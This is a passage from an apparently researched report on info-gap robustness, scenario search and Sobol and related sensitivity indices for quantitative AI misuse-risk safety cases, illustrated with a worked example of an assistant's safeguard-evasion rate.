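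Analysts could instead measure how much of the range is safe, but this too depends on arbitrary choices. The worked example's conclusion fails when f is above 0.40, so it holds for 40% of the possible values. On a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, it holds for about 87% of the range.

Locality is much less of a problem for a reported margin. Mark Burgman, an ecologist who worked on both the rhino and the fire-ant studies, defended the method in 2008 by arguing that managers eventually have to settle on one plan and buy the land or build the fence. They then want to know how far the estimates behind that plan can be wrong before it stops performing acceptably. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, replied that ecologists had instead presented the method as a way to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, and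 that he knew of no paper in the field that used it expressly to examine a decision already made. But he agrees that the method measures the size of the safe region around a given estimate. He considers this an easier question and, when the estimate is a wild guess, "not so interesting".

Info-gap analysis gives the reviewer of a safety case, who has one system and one set of estimates to examine, a boundary that does not depend on those estimates. The conclusion fails wherever N·u·f exceeds 0.08, and a new estimate of f changes where the search starts but not where this boundary lies. If N and u are at their nominal values, the conclusion fails when f exceeds 40%, whether the company estimates f at 5% or at 10%. Readers who disagree with the company's estimates can measure the distance to the boundary from their own.

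Sniedovich also accepts that solid data or long experience can justify an analysis centered on one estimate. He adds that the uncertainty is then not severe, and that info-gap theory "cannot have it both ways". A developer can accept this, because it only has to claim that its argument tolerates errors of a certain size, not that its margin protects against severe uncertainty.

### An old model under a new name

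In his 2006 book, Ben-Haim described info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich replies that it is an instance of the *maximin* rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. A decision-maker following this rule assumes that each option will lead to its worst possible outcome, and so chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich illustrates this with sealed envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202, and another contains one of six amounts, from $2 to $500 million. A maximin player prefers the first because it contains at least $201.

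To put info-gap analysis in this form, imagine that the company picks a horizon h and nature then picks the worst values in U(h). The company scores h if the risk still meets the limit and zero if it does not:

ĥ = max over h of { min over U(h) of h × [R ≤ limit] },

where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. If the company picks h = 0.8, the worst risk is 0.058 and it scores 0.8. If it picks h = 1.2, the worst risk is 0.106 and it scores nothing. Its best choice is h = 1, which is the robustness. When there are several options, the company picks an option and a horizon together.

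The proof is sound. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, grants that a modeler can always redescribe a maximin choice as an info-gap choice and vice versa, but maintains that the two differ for the decision-maker. Someone using ordinary maximin must specify how large the errors could be, whereas someone using info-gap must specify what outcome is good enough.

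Maximin and info-gap analysis can then disagree. Suppose the company believes that errors could reach h = 1.5 and wants to keep the risk within 0.04. With errors that large, the worst-case risk is 0.156 for the assistant and 0.125 for the weaker model, so maximin favors the weaker model. Info-gap analysis favors the assistant, which tolerates larger errors before its worst-case risk exceeds 0.04. Neither option can guarantee that limit if errors reach 1.5. Still, info-gap analysis is easier to apply to a safety case, which includes a risk limit but seldom a defensible bound on its errors.

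Sniedovich also traces the method to the *radius of stability*, a measure from about 1960 that is common in control theory. It is the distance a system can move in any direction from its nominal state before it stops meeting a requirement. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Sniedovich compares the estimate to a point in the middle of a page. If the point can move up to 12 centimeters in any direction without breaking the requirement, the radius is 12 centimeters. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), Sniedovich calls this measure "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities vast. Burgman and Helen Regan defended the method in 2014. Sniedovich replied in *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014) that if there had ever been a gap for info-gap theory to fill, others had filled it decades earlier.

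He seems to be right about the history, but this does not count against a reported margin, because a developer needs the calculation to be correct, whether or not it is new. "Radius of stability" may even be the better name, since it reminds readers that the margin surrounds a particular estimate.

The connection to older methods also shows how far to trust info-gap analysis when choosing between options. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) considers how many animals in an imported herd of 250 to test for disease. The cost of testing rises roughly with the square of the number tested. If an infected animal gets through, the loss is 10 million units. If any animal tests positive, officials destroy the whole herd at a cost of 100,000. The chance r that a given animal is infected is very small but unknown.

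Troffaes and Gosling solved the problem in three ways. For their info-gap analysis, they set a limit on the expected loss. With a limit of 3 million, the most robust choice is to test ten animals, which keeps the expected loss within the limit for any r up to about 0.0015. For a Bayesian analysis, they assumed a probability distribution for r with an average of 0.0016, and again found that officials should test ten animals, at an expected loss of almost exactly 3 million. This agreement does not surprise them, because they had assumed a similar degree of uncertainty in both analyses.

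The third analysis uses every probability distribution that keeps r between 0 and 0.0015. It discards an option if another option has a lower expected loss under every one of them. The remaining options, called *maximal*, include every number of tests from one to ten. Officials could defend any of the ten, and info-gap analysis selects the most cautious.

Troffaes and Gosling then proved that such agreement is common. They compared info-gap analysis with *Γ-minimax* (gamma-minimax), a rule that selects the option whose highest expected loss across a set of distributions is lowest. The two rules select the same option if, at the horizon in question, the lowest value of this highest expected loss that any option can achieve equals the limit and starts to rise as soon as the horizon grows further. Every Γ-minimax option is also maximal, so under these conditions no rival to the most robust option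 does better under every distribution.

The first condition can fail if the worst-case loss jumps. Suppose one option's worst-case loss is always one unit lower than another's, but both jump past the limit at the same horizon. Info-gap analysis then rates the options as equally robust, though anyone would prefer the first. An AI risk model could contain such a jump, for instance at the point where a single jailbreak starts to work on every kind of request. When the second condition fails, info-gap analysis can be the better guide. If two options both lose nothing at a small horizon, Γ-minimax ranks them equally there, while info-gap analysis favors the one that still loses nothing up to a larger horizon.

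The theorem offers modest reassurance to a company choosing between options. It rules out choosing an option that another would beat under every distribution in the set, but in the herd problem nine other options also pass that test.

### The choice of scale

Info-gap theory does not settle how fast the error in each estimate should grow as h increases, so critics call the scale arbitrary. If the company treats f as four times as uncertain as N and u, the condition becomes

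(1 + 4h)(1 + h)² = 8,

which gives a robustness of about 0.57. At that horizon, f is 3.3 times its nominal estimate and the other two quantities are 1.6 times theirs.

| Assumption | Robustness | N at failure | u at failure | f at failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f estimated at 0.05, equal fractional errors | 1.00 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.10 |
| f estimated at 0.10, equal fractional errors | 0.59 | 15.9 | 0.032 | 0.159 |
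| f estimated at 0.05 but four times as uncertain | 0.57 | 15.7 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

All three rows describe the same assistant and the same limit. The values at failure multiply to 0.08 in every row, so the rows are different points on one boundary. The last two points are almost the same, but for different reasons. In one row the company thinks its safeguards are worse, and in the other it is less sure of them.

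"Four times as uncertain" can mean more than one thing. The company could measure errors as factors instead of fractions, so that when N and u are too low by a factor of k, f may be too low by a factor of k⁴. Then k⁶ = 8 and k is about 1.41, so f could be four times its estimate, and N and u could each be about 1.41 times theirs.

The choice of scale can change which option ranks as more robust. At a limit of 0.04, the assistant is more robust than the weaker model if all the errors grow at the same rate. If the error in f grows four times as fast, the assistant's robustness drops from 0.59 to about 0.32, below the weaker model's 0.41. A company can therefore defend its ranking only if it can justify its scale or show that the same option wins on every reasonable scale.

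A reported margin is less vulnerable because the choice of scale changes the robustness figure but not whether the underlying statement is true. The conclusion holds if all three quantities double, and also if f triples while the other two increase by 50%. Readers can judge such statements if they see the actual values.

### Plausibility by the back door

*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the method and listed four concerns: it depends on the initial estimates, its search is local, its scale is arbitrary, and users bring in ideas about plausibility as they go along. In a passage that Sniedovich reproduces, Hayes and colleagues argue that bringing in plausibility is incompatible with the theory's core premise, because the method is meant for situations in which nobody can say how likely an error of a given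 size is.

In the fire-ant study, Burgman and colleagues rejected low search effort because of a judgment about the likely size of errors. That judgment was sensible, but it did not come from the info-gap calculation. Jim Hall and a co-author went further in a 2009 paper on flood management, explicitly assuming that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Sniedovich regards this as an unacknowledged repair to the method, since he finds no such assumption in Ben-Haim's books.

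A margin does need some judgment of how large the errors are likely to be before it can support a decision. Suppose the errors in the worked example's three estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with true values as likely to lie above the estimates as below. The robustness is 1 however large the errors typically are, but the chance that R exceeds the limit varies. It is about 0.15% if about two-thirds of true values lie within a factor of 1.5 of their estimates, about 4% if that factor is 2, and about 14% if it is 3.

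Hayes and colleagues are therefore right that analysts need judgments of plausibility, and anyone who recommends the most robust option under severe uncertainty has to explain where those judgments came from. A developer who reports a margin can meet this objection by calculating how large an error the argument tolerates, and then giving separate reasons for thinking that larger errors are unlikely. Ben-Haim allows for this when he says that the analyst must judge whether the robustness is large enough. A reviewer who accepts the calculation can still reject the judgment that the margin is large enough.

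This division also requires less of a reviewer than a full risk distribution would. To accept a robustness of 1, the reviewer has to believe that none of the three quantities is more than twice its estimate, or that any larger error is offset by smaller errors in the others. The reviewer does not have to say how likely each error within that limit is.

Hayes and colleagues add that ecologists have applied the method almost entirely to uncertain parameters and have mostly ignored uncertainty about the model's form and about how the parameters depend on one another, which can be just as severe. A developer who varied only N, u and f would make the same mistake, so Hayes and colleagues' advice not to use the method by default applies to safety cases too.

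### Is the more robust option more likely to succeed?

Ben-Haim's strongest defense is a set of theorems about probability. If the more robust of two options is also more likely to meet the requirement, an analyst can choose the better one by comparing their robustness, without knowing any probabilities. Ben-Haim calls this the *proxy property* because robustness stands in for the probability of success.

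His simplest case is a choice between an option with a certain outcome and one with an uncertain outcome. The certain option is sure to succeed if its outcome is good enough and sure to fail otherwise, in which case the uncertain option cannot be less likely to succeed. The more robust option is therefore at least as likely to succeed in both cases.

In a more interesting case, an animal has one hour left to find food before nightfall. Its present site reliably yields 1 unit of energy an hour. Another site probably yields 1.1, but that estimate is very uncertain. The animal can move after 0.1 hours or after 0.4. Moving early has the higher expected yield, 1.09 units against 1.06. But if the animal needs only 0.98 units to survive the night, moving late is more robust.

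Moving late is also more likely to succeed. An animal that moves late survives if the new site yields at least 0.967 units an hour, while one that moves early needs at least 0.978. Any yield that is enough for the early mover is also enough for the late one, so the late mover's chance of survival is at least as high under any probability distribution. If the animal needs more than 1 unit, the order reverses, and moving early is both more robust and more likely to succeed.

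Ben-Haim proves that ranking the options by robustness matches ranking them by probability of success if the outcome depends on a single uncertain number, the outcome changes in only one direction as that number rises, and neither the info-gap sets nor the true probabilities depend on which option the animal chooses. The proof also requires some technical conditions.

The AI company would meet the conditions if the number of attempts, N, were its only uncertain quantity. The assistant would then stay within the limit of 0.08 for up to 80 attempts a year and the weaker model for up to 40, so the assistant would be at least as likely to stay within the limit whatever the distribution of N. But the company is unsure of N, u and f for the assistant and of N and v for the weaker model. It could combine each option's uncertain quantities into one number, the risk, but the range and probabilities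 of that number would differ between the options.

For such cases Ben-Haim has a more general theorem, which requires the info-gap sets and the true probabilities to be "coherent". The first part of this condition is that an option has the higher probability of success. The second, given the theorem's other premises, amounts to the same option having the higher robustness. The general theorem therefore comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. It is useful in special cases where an analyst can establish coherence without knowing the exact probabilities, and Ben-Haim works through several, including investments whose returns follow a normal distribution. He acknowledges that many other distributions are not coherent with his sets, and that greater robustness does not always bring a higher probability of success.

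The collapse of the safeguards shows how the property can fail. Suppose the limit is again 0.04 and there is a 10% chance that a published jailbreak raises f to 1, while every estimate is otherwise exactly right. The assistant is the more robust option, but it has a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, while the weaker model has no chance of doing so.

Ben-Haim suggests that experience can lead decision-makers to suitable sets even if they never learn the probabilities, because animals and investors that rely on unsuitable sets do worse and drop out. He cites evidence that robust strategies are widespread in foraging and financial markets. But a foraging animal gets feedback every day. The AI company has promised fewer than one added attack every twelve and a half years, so it could use badly chosen sets for a decade without finding out. The theorems therefore support some choices between closely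 similar options, but a developer who relies on them has to show that their conditions hold. The theorems don't help justify a margin for a single system, because there is no second option to compare it with.

### Searching many scenarios instead

In *robust decision making*, analysts run each policy through many scenarios and look for the conditions under which it fails, rather than working outward from one estimate. Robert Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the goal as better decisions rather than better predictions. Lempert, of the research organization RAND, developed the approach with two colleagues and later joined Hall to compare it with info-gap analysis.

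*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied both methods to paths for greenhouse gas emissions. In its model, the climate may change abruptly beyond an unknown threshold, which policymakers may learn more about over time. The methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Both represent uncertainty as sets of possible futures, but they differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities. The similar recommendations are some evidence that a search around one estimate need not mislead in practice, though they come from a single problem.

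Sniedovich had reviewed a draft of the study in 2011. The study compared four strategies under 2,662 combinations of parameter values, giving about 10,600 results. He objected that with so few results, the team could have checked every strategy against every combination and had no reason to settle for a local search. He also noted that the draft's claims for info-gap analysis were more modest than those its users generally made. According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both summarize trade-offs to help decision-makers judge. Sniedovich saw this as an attempt to repackage the theory, since Ben-Haim and others do rank options by robustness. Whatever the motive, the draft's position is more defensible than theirs.

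His point about exhaustive checking also applies to small AI risk models. The company in the worked example could set each of its three estimates to half, one, two and four times its nominal value, which makes 64 scenarios. The risk exceeds 0.08 in ten of them. In all ten, at least one estimate is too low by a factor of four and another by at least a factor of two. A reviewer would learn from this what kind of error to look for, which they could not learn from a robustness of 1.

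The count of ten depends on which multiples the company tries, so, like the robustness, it is not a probability. The search, like an info-gap analysis, can find only failures that the formula can represent. But the company can add any scenario it has reason to fear, including the complete collapse of its safeguards. With equal fractional errors, an info-gap search would not reach f = 1 until h = 19, and it stops at h = 1.

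## What does Sobol sensitivity analysis add?

Sobol sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a risk model's result. A developer can use it to decide which assumption to study first, or which inputs to leave out of a more demanding calculation. It does not show how far the conclusion is from failing. It also needs a probability distribution for every input, which info-gap analysis does not.

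### Why not change one input at a time?

Analysts often test a model by changing one input and holding the others fixed. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models for valuing investments, most non-specialists mean only this by "sensitivity analysis". The method misses *interactions*, effects that appear only when several inputs change together.

In the worked example, doubling N, u or f alone raises the risk R by 0.01. An analyst who added up the three increases would expect R to be 0.04 if all three doubled. The info-gap calculation gave 0.08, so more than half of the true increase comes from interactions.

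*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against varying one input at a time, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a cube. The cube's three dimensions are the ranges of three inputs, with the nominal estimates at the center. Moving one input at a time to its extremes reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

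The corners matter for safety because several estimates are wrong at once there. The argument is weaker when an analyst can identify the worst corner from the formula, as in the worked example. In a large simulation, analysts may not know in advance which corner is worst.

### Dividing up the variance

The alternative is named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. An analyst gives every input a probability distribution, varies all the inputs at once and calculates the variance of the output, which is its average squared distance from the mean. If the inputs are independent, this variance divides exactly into a part for each input alone, a part for each pair, and so on up to a part for all of them together.

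Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa (2025), in *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*, give the two standard measures. The *first-order index* of an input X is

S = Var(E[R | X]) / Var(R).

To calculate the first-order Sobol index of an input X, an analyst fixes X at some value, averages the output R over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance of R, is the share of the variance that the analyst can expect to remove by learning X exactly.

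The *total index* is

T = 1 − Var(E[R | all inputs except X]) / Var(R).

The total index of an input X is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except X. It includes all the interactions that involve X, so it is larger than the first-order index whenever X interacts with another input. Total indices can add up to more than one because each interaction counts toward every input involved. Fixing an input whose total index is near zero has little effect on the variance.

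For most models no one can work out these quantities by hand, so analysts estimate them by sampling:

1. Draw two independent sets of input values, A and B, and run the model on both.
2. For each input, make a hybrid set by copying A but taking that one input from B, and run the model on the hybrid.
3. Compare the results. A run from A and its hybrid differ in only one input, so half their average squared difference, divided by the total variance, estimates that input's total index. A run from B and the same hybrid have only that input in common, so the covariance of their results, divided by the total variance, estimates its first-order index.

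With n draws and d inputs, this takes n(d + 2) runs. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026), a study of satellite design, needed 1,000 × (18 + 2) = 20,000 runs for 18 uncertain inputs.

When each run is slow, analysts can train an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation of the model. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tried this on a model of metal strength with ten inputs. An emulator trained on 1,000 runs gave nearly the same indices as a direct calculation with two million runs, while the direct calculation was unreliable with only 1,000. An AI risk model that consists of a formula or a small network takes almost no time to run, so analysts rarely need an emulator to calculate its ordinary Sobol indices.

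### Which estimate should the company study?

To apply the method to the worked example, the company has to say how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose the three inputs are independent and their means equal the nominal estimates. Suppose also that the standard deviation is half the mean for N and u, and equal to the mean for f, because the company knows least about how well its safeguards hold. The variance divided by the squared mean is then 0.25 for N and u, and 1 for f.

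When independent inputs multiply, these relative variances combine simply. For R the relative variance is

1.25 × 1.25 × 2 − 1 = 2.125.

The first-order index of f is therefore 1/2.125, or 0.47. The total index of f is the average share of the variance that would remain if the company knew N and u exactly but not f, which is 1 − (1.25 × 1.25 − 1)/2.125, or 0.74.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Breaking point |
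|---|---|---|---|
| N, misuse attempts per year | 0.12 | 0.29 | 8 times the estimate |
| u, increase in the chance of success | 0.12 | 0.29 | 8 times the estimate |
| f, share of attempts that evade the safeguards | 0.47 | 0.74 | 8 times the estimate |

The first-order indices add up to 0.71, and interactions account for the other 0.29. The breaking points are all the same because the formula treats the three inputs alike, so they don't help the company decide which estimate to study first. The indices do, because they reflect how unsure the company is of each estimate.

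If the inputs are also *lognormal* (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the chance that the true R exceeds the limit of 0.08 is about 0.7%. That chance would drop to about 0.03% if a careful study showed that f was exactly 0.05, but only to about 0.4% if the study instead showed that N was exactly 10.

But a study of f could also show that the chance of exceeding the limit is higher than 0.7%. Averaged over the study's possible results, the chance is still 0.7%. The study is worth doing because it helps the company learn whether its assistant is one of the safe cases or the unsafe ones, but the assistant becomes safer only if the company acts on the result.

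### Four times the risk, the same indices

If the expected number of attempts is 40 a year instead of 10, with the same relative uncertainty, the mean risk rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises from about 0.7% to about 12%. Every Sobol index stays the same, because the indices are shares of the variance of R, and multiplying R by four multiplies the total variance and each part of it by 16.

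The limit does not appear in the formulas, so a safety case that reported only its Sobol indices would look the same in both situations. An info-gap analysis would differ, because the robustness would fall from 1 to 0.26 and the breaking point of each input would fall from eight times its estimate to twice its estimate. A developer can use Sobol indices to decide which assumption to study, but needs another method to learn how far the conclusion is from failing.

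Engineering models show the same gap. *Estimating Inconsistency Response Surfaces under Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical System Development* (Mäkelburg, Schwabe and Acosta, 2026) examines 48 scenarios in which engineers describe one system with several models. For example, one model might estimate how a patient's body regulates glucose while another sets the insulin dose. The models are inconsistent if no state of the system satisfies them all. The study varied the size and position of the uncertain region and the correlation between uncertain quantities, using 16,384 evaluations for these three parameters. It classed a setting as unacceptable if most of the sampled states were inconsistent.

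In nearly every field, position had the largest first-order index, between 0.36 and 0.45, followed by size at 0.24 to 0.37. Correlation's first-order index never exceeded 0.08. In both a medical-device scenario and a satellite scenario, size and position mattered about equally and correlation hardly mattered. Yet the medical device had a narrow range of acceptable settings, and the team found no acceptable settings for the satellite. A heating and ventilation scenario, in which position mattered somewhat more, had a broad acceptable range. The indices alone were not enough to tell which system had room for error.

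### Cars, surveys and cyberattacks

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometers an hour. Engineers simulate each dangerous scenario and compare the estimated risk with a risk budget. When the first estimate exceeds the budget, as it typically does, they can either redesign the system or collect data to replace conservative assumptions with more realistic ones. Sensitivity analysis helps them find the changes that would lower the estimate most.

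In one illustrative example, another vehicle partly blocks the car's lane. The estimated rate of injuries above a certain severity is about one per million hours, roughly ten times the whole risk budget. Plots of the simulated cases show that the car's own speed contributes most to the risk and that more accurate control would barely help. The engineers reject a lower speed limit for the whole system because drivers could then seldom use the system. Data from other cars show that vehicles intrude when the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it. They vary only that limit until the risk fits the budget.

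Werling and colleagues recommend variance-based indices when a scenario has too many inputs to plot, but their example uses plots and varies a single parameter. A safety case team following this procedure may refine its conservative assumptions until the estimate meets the budget, then stop without ever examining the optimistic ones. It should examine both, starting with the assumptions that have the largest indices.

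Sobol indices also work in Bayesian networks like the one in the fire-ant study. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, built a network from a survey of 1,506 people in Germany and calculated how much of the uncertainty about one answer the other answers explained. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. The distributions in this network come from survey data, whereas a developer estimating rare misuse would have to rely mostly on judgment.

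Among models of AI risk, the closest examples come from the research organization SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose using sensitivity analysis to find the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of risk. Setting priorities matters because a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

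A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The paper uses *Borgonovo's delta*, which measures how much learning the value of one factor changes the whole distribution of risk. This is a reasonable choice because delta does not require independent inputs, and each simulated case in these models takes all its values from the same expert. The paper does not report Sobol indices, and no other frontier AI risk model is known to report them.

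The paper found that no single factor was enough to explain the uncertainty in the total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly. This doesn't follow from that finding alone. In the worked example, no input explains all the variance either, yet the first-order index of f is four times that of N.

The paper also divides the increase in risk due to AI among the four factors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its own increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers, quadrupled their chance of success and changed nothing else, one-third of the increase would go to the number of attackers and two-thirds to the chance of success. No factor dominated across all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker never had the largest share. These shares show where AI changes the risk. They don't show which estimates are least certain,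 because a factor could account for most of the increase even if everyone agreed on its value.

The distributions behind these results are doubtful. Human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks against smaller firms. Language models simulated experts for the other eight. Where the paper could compare the two, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates, and also varied less from one expert to another. If this makes a distribution too narrow, the factor it describes will look less important than it is. The paper presents its results as illustrative rather than as forecasts.

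### Where do the distributions come from?

The company in the worked example has the same difficulty. If it gave f the same relative variance as N and u, 0.25, all three first-order indices would be 0.26 and all three total indices 0.41, so the indices would no longer give a reason to study f first. The calculated chance of exceeding the limit would also drop, from about 0.7% to about 0.16%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the safeguards.

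A company might be tempted to make such a change. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the economist Edward Leamer, warn that an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of results, and that modelers may "massage" the inputs to narrow it. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainties. A safety case reviewer could ask for the record behind each distribution, such as how far past red-team estimates of f differed from what happened in use.

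The analyst can also test whether the indices depend on the chosen input distributions. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the distributions changed the ranking of the inputs. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) suggests starting with wide distributions that put more probability near the nominal estimates, calculating the indices, and then checking whether they change as the distributions do. If f ranks first throughout, the company can be fairly confident that f is the input to study first, though a stable ranking is not evidence that the risk is below the limit.

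Even perfectly accurate indices can hide large differences in rare outcomes, because they depend only on variance. Suppose N is either 5 or 15, u is either 0.01 or 0.03, and f is either 0 or 0.10, with each value equally likely. These inputs have the same means and variances as before, so every Sobol index is the same. But R can never be higher than

15 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.045,

so it cannot exceed the limit at all. With lognormal inputs, the chance was 0.7%. The difference lies in the extremes of the distributions, where a developer usually has the least data.

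### Indices for crossing the limit

Engineers who study rare failures have adapted the method to take account of the limit. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, explain that the usual indices describe the central part of the output's distribution, whereas a safety analyst needs to know what leads to failure. *Target* indices therefore replace R with a variable that equals 1 if R exceeds the limit and 0 if it does not. If p is the chance of exceeding the limit, the variance of this variable is p(1 − p), and the first-order target index of an input X is

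Var(P(R > limit | X)) / [p(1 − p)].

The target index measures how much the chance of failure changes as the input X changes. The total target index is defined in the same way. In the worked example with lognormal inputs, the target indices are quite different from the ordinary ones.

| Index | N | u | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first-order | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary, total | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
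| Target, first-order, mean risk 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Target, total, mean risk 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Target, first-order, mean risk 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Target, total, mean risk 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

At a mean risk of 0.01, the first-order target indices add up to only 0.20. Interactions account for the other 80%, because R usually exceeds the limit only when more than one estimate is much too low. The input f is still the most important, but N and u matter far more to failure than their ordinary indices indicate. N has an ordinary total index of only 0.29 but a total target index of 0.65, so a company that settled for a rough estimate of N because of its ordinary index would be neglecting an important input.

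Unlike the ordinary indices, the target indices change when the mean risk rises to 0.04, because failure is then less rare and a single bad estimate is more often enough to cause it. But the target indices are still shares and don't give the chance of failure, so the company would have to report that chance alongside them (0.7% at the lower mean risk, 12% at the higher).

These indices take many model runs to estimate when failures are rare. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) states that simple random sampling needs about 10^(r+2) runs to estimate a probability of 10^(−r) to within 10%. A probability of 0.7% would take about 15,000 runs, and one in a million would take 100 million. The paper's method uses a single sample of failures, which engineers may already have from estimating the failure probability, and needs no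 further model runs.

### When the inputs are not independent

Sobol indices can't be read as shares of the variance when the inputs depend on one another, as they probably do in AI misuse. Murray and colleagues expect more attackers to try when attacks are more likely to succeed, but they left this link out of their models to simplify computation. A company that treated N and f as independent in the worked example would make the same simplification.

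*Shapley effects* are a common remedy. They are based on Lloyd Shapley's formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. An analyst treats the inputs as known one by one, records how much more of the variance each addition explains, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order. In the worked example, learning f explains another 0.47 of the variance if f comes first, 0.59 if second and 0.74 if last, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.60. N and u each have an effect of 0.20. The three effects add up to one, and would still do so if the inputs were dependent.

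Il Idrissi and colleagues combined this with the target approach, so that each input's share measures its contribution to whether the output crosses the limit. They applied the method to models of a river flood and the COVID-19 epidemic. The number of input combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Monteiro and colleagues note that earlier methods for these target effects typically handled fewer than ten inputs, and they designed theirs for larger models.

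Shapley effects are hard to interpret, even though they add up to a neat total. Monteiro and colleagues point out that they do not separate interaction from dependence, and that an input with no influence on the output can still receive a positive share. For instance, the number of online posts about jailbreaks does not appear in the formula for R. If an analyst listed it as an input and it rose and fell with f, it would receive some of f's share. Shapley effects also reflect only the dependence that the analyst has put into the model, so they cannot reveal a common cause that the analyst left out.

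### Shifting the distributions

*Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles* (2017) describes an index that comes closer to measuring a margin. The analyst replaces the distribution of one input with a slightly different one and recalculates the chance of exceeding a threshold, which shows how that chance changes if the original distribution was wrong.

In the worked example, doubling every value in the distribution of f raises its mean from 5% to 10% and the chance of exceeding the limit from about 0.7% to about 3.3%. Doubling N or u has exactly the same effect on that chance. Moving one input's distribution up by one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale instead raises the chance to about 4.4% if the input is f, but only to about 2.1% if it is N or u. The ranking of the inputs therefore depends on which shifts the analyst treats as equal.

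*An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis* (Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. Nuclear engineers simulate a reactor losing its coolant, using dozens of physical parameters that they know only imprecisely. Moving the mean of each parameter's distribution by the same amount could be a trivial change for one parameter and a drastic change for another. Gauchy and colleagues therefore measure each change by the *Fisher distance*, which reflects how easily data could distinguish the new distribution from the old. By this measure, the shifts of one standard deviation in the worked example are equal, but the doublings are not.

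The method assumes that the inputs are independent and that analysts know the range of possible values for each. The company would therefore have to defend a maximum for N, which has no obvious upper bound.

The company can also keep shifting a distribution until the result is no longer acceptable. If it can justify accepting a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the distribution of f can move up by a factor of about 2.4, to a mean of roughly 12%, provided the other distributions are right. This is much less than the factor of eight at the breaking point of f, because it also allows for N and u being too low.

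## What if assumptions fail together, or the model has the wrong form?

In the worked example, the share of misuse attempts that evade the safeguards, f, is a single number. Suppose an attacker actually has to get past two safeguards. The model wrongly answers 25% of harmful requests, and a separate filter misses 20% of them. If the two fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past both is

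0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05,

which is the nominal estimate of f. But a request that fools the model may also be more likely to fool the filter. If their failures coincide as far as possible, every request that the filter misses also gets past the model, so f is 0.20 and R is 0.04. The conclusion still holds, but the joint margin falls from 1 to 2^(1/3) − 1, or about 0.26. Neither safeguard is worse than the company thought. Its only mistake was to multiply the two rates.

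Links between N, u and f make errors beyond the joint margin more likely. They don't lower the margin itself, because the info-gap calculation already lets all three be wrong at once. For errors typically within a factor of two, the chance that R exceeds the limit rises from about 4% if the errors are independent to about 16% if all three estimates are always wrong by the same factor. A widely shared jailbreak could create such a link by raising f and attracting more attempts at the same time.

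### One cause, several failures

Engineers speak of a *common-cause failure* when a single event or flaw defeats several protections. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), separates the common cause from each barrier's own failures. If q is the chance that a common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each one fails when it does not, then

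P(both fail) = q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂.

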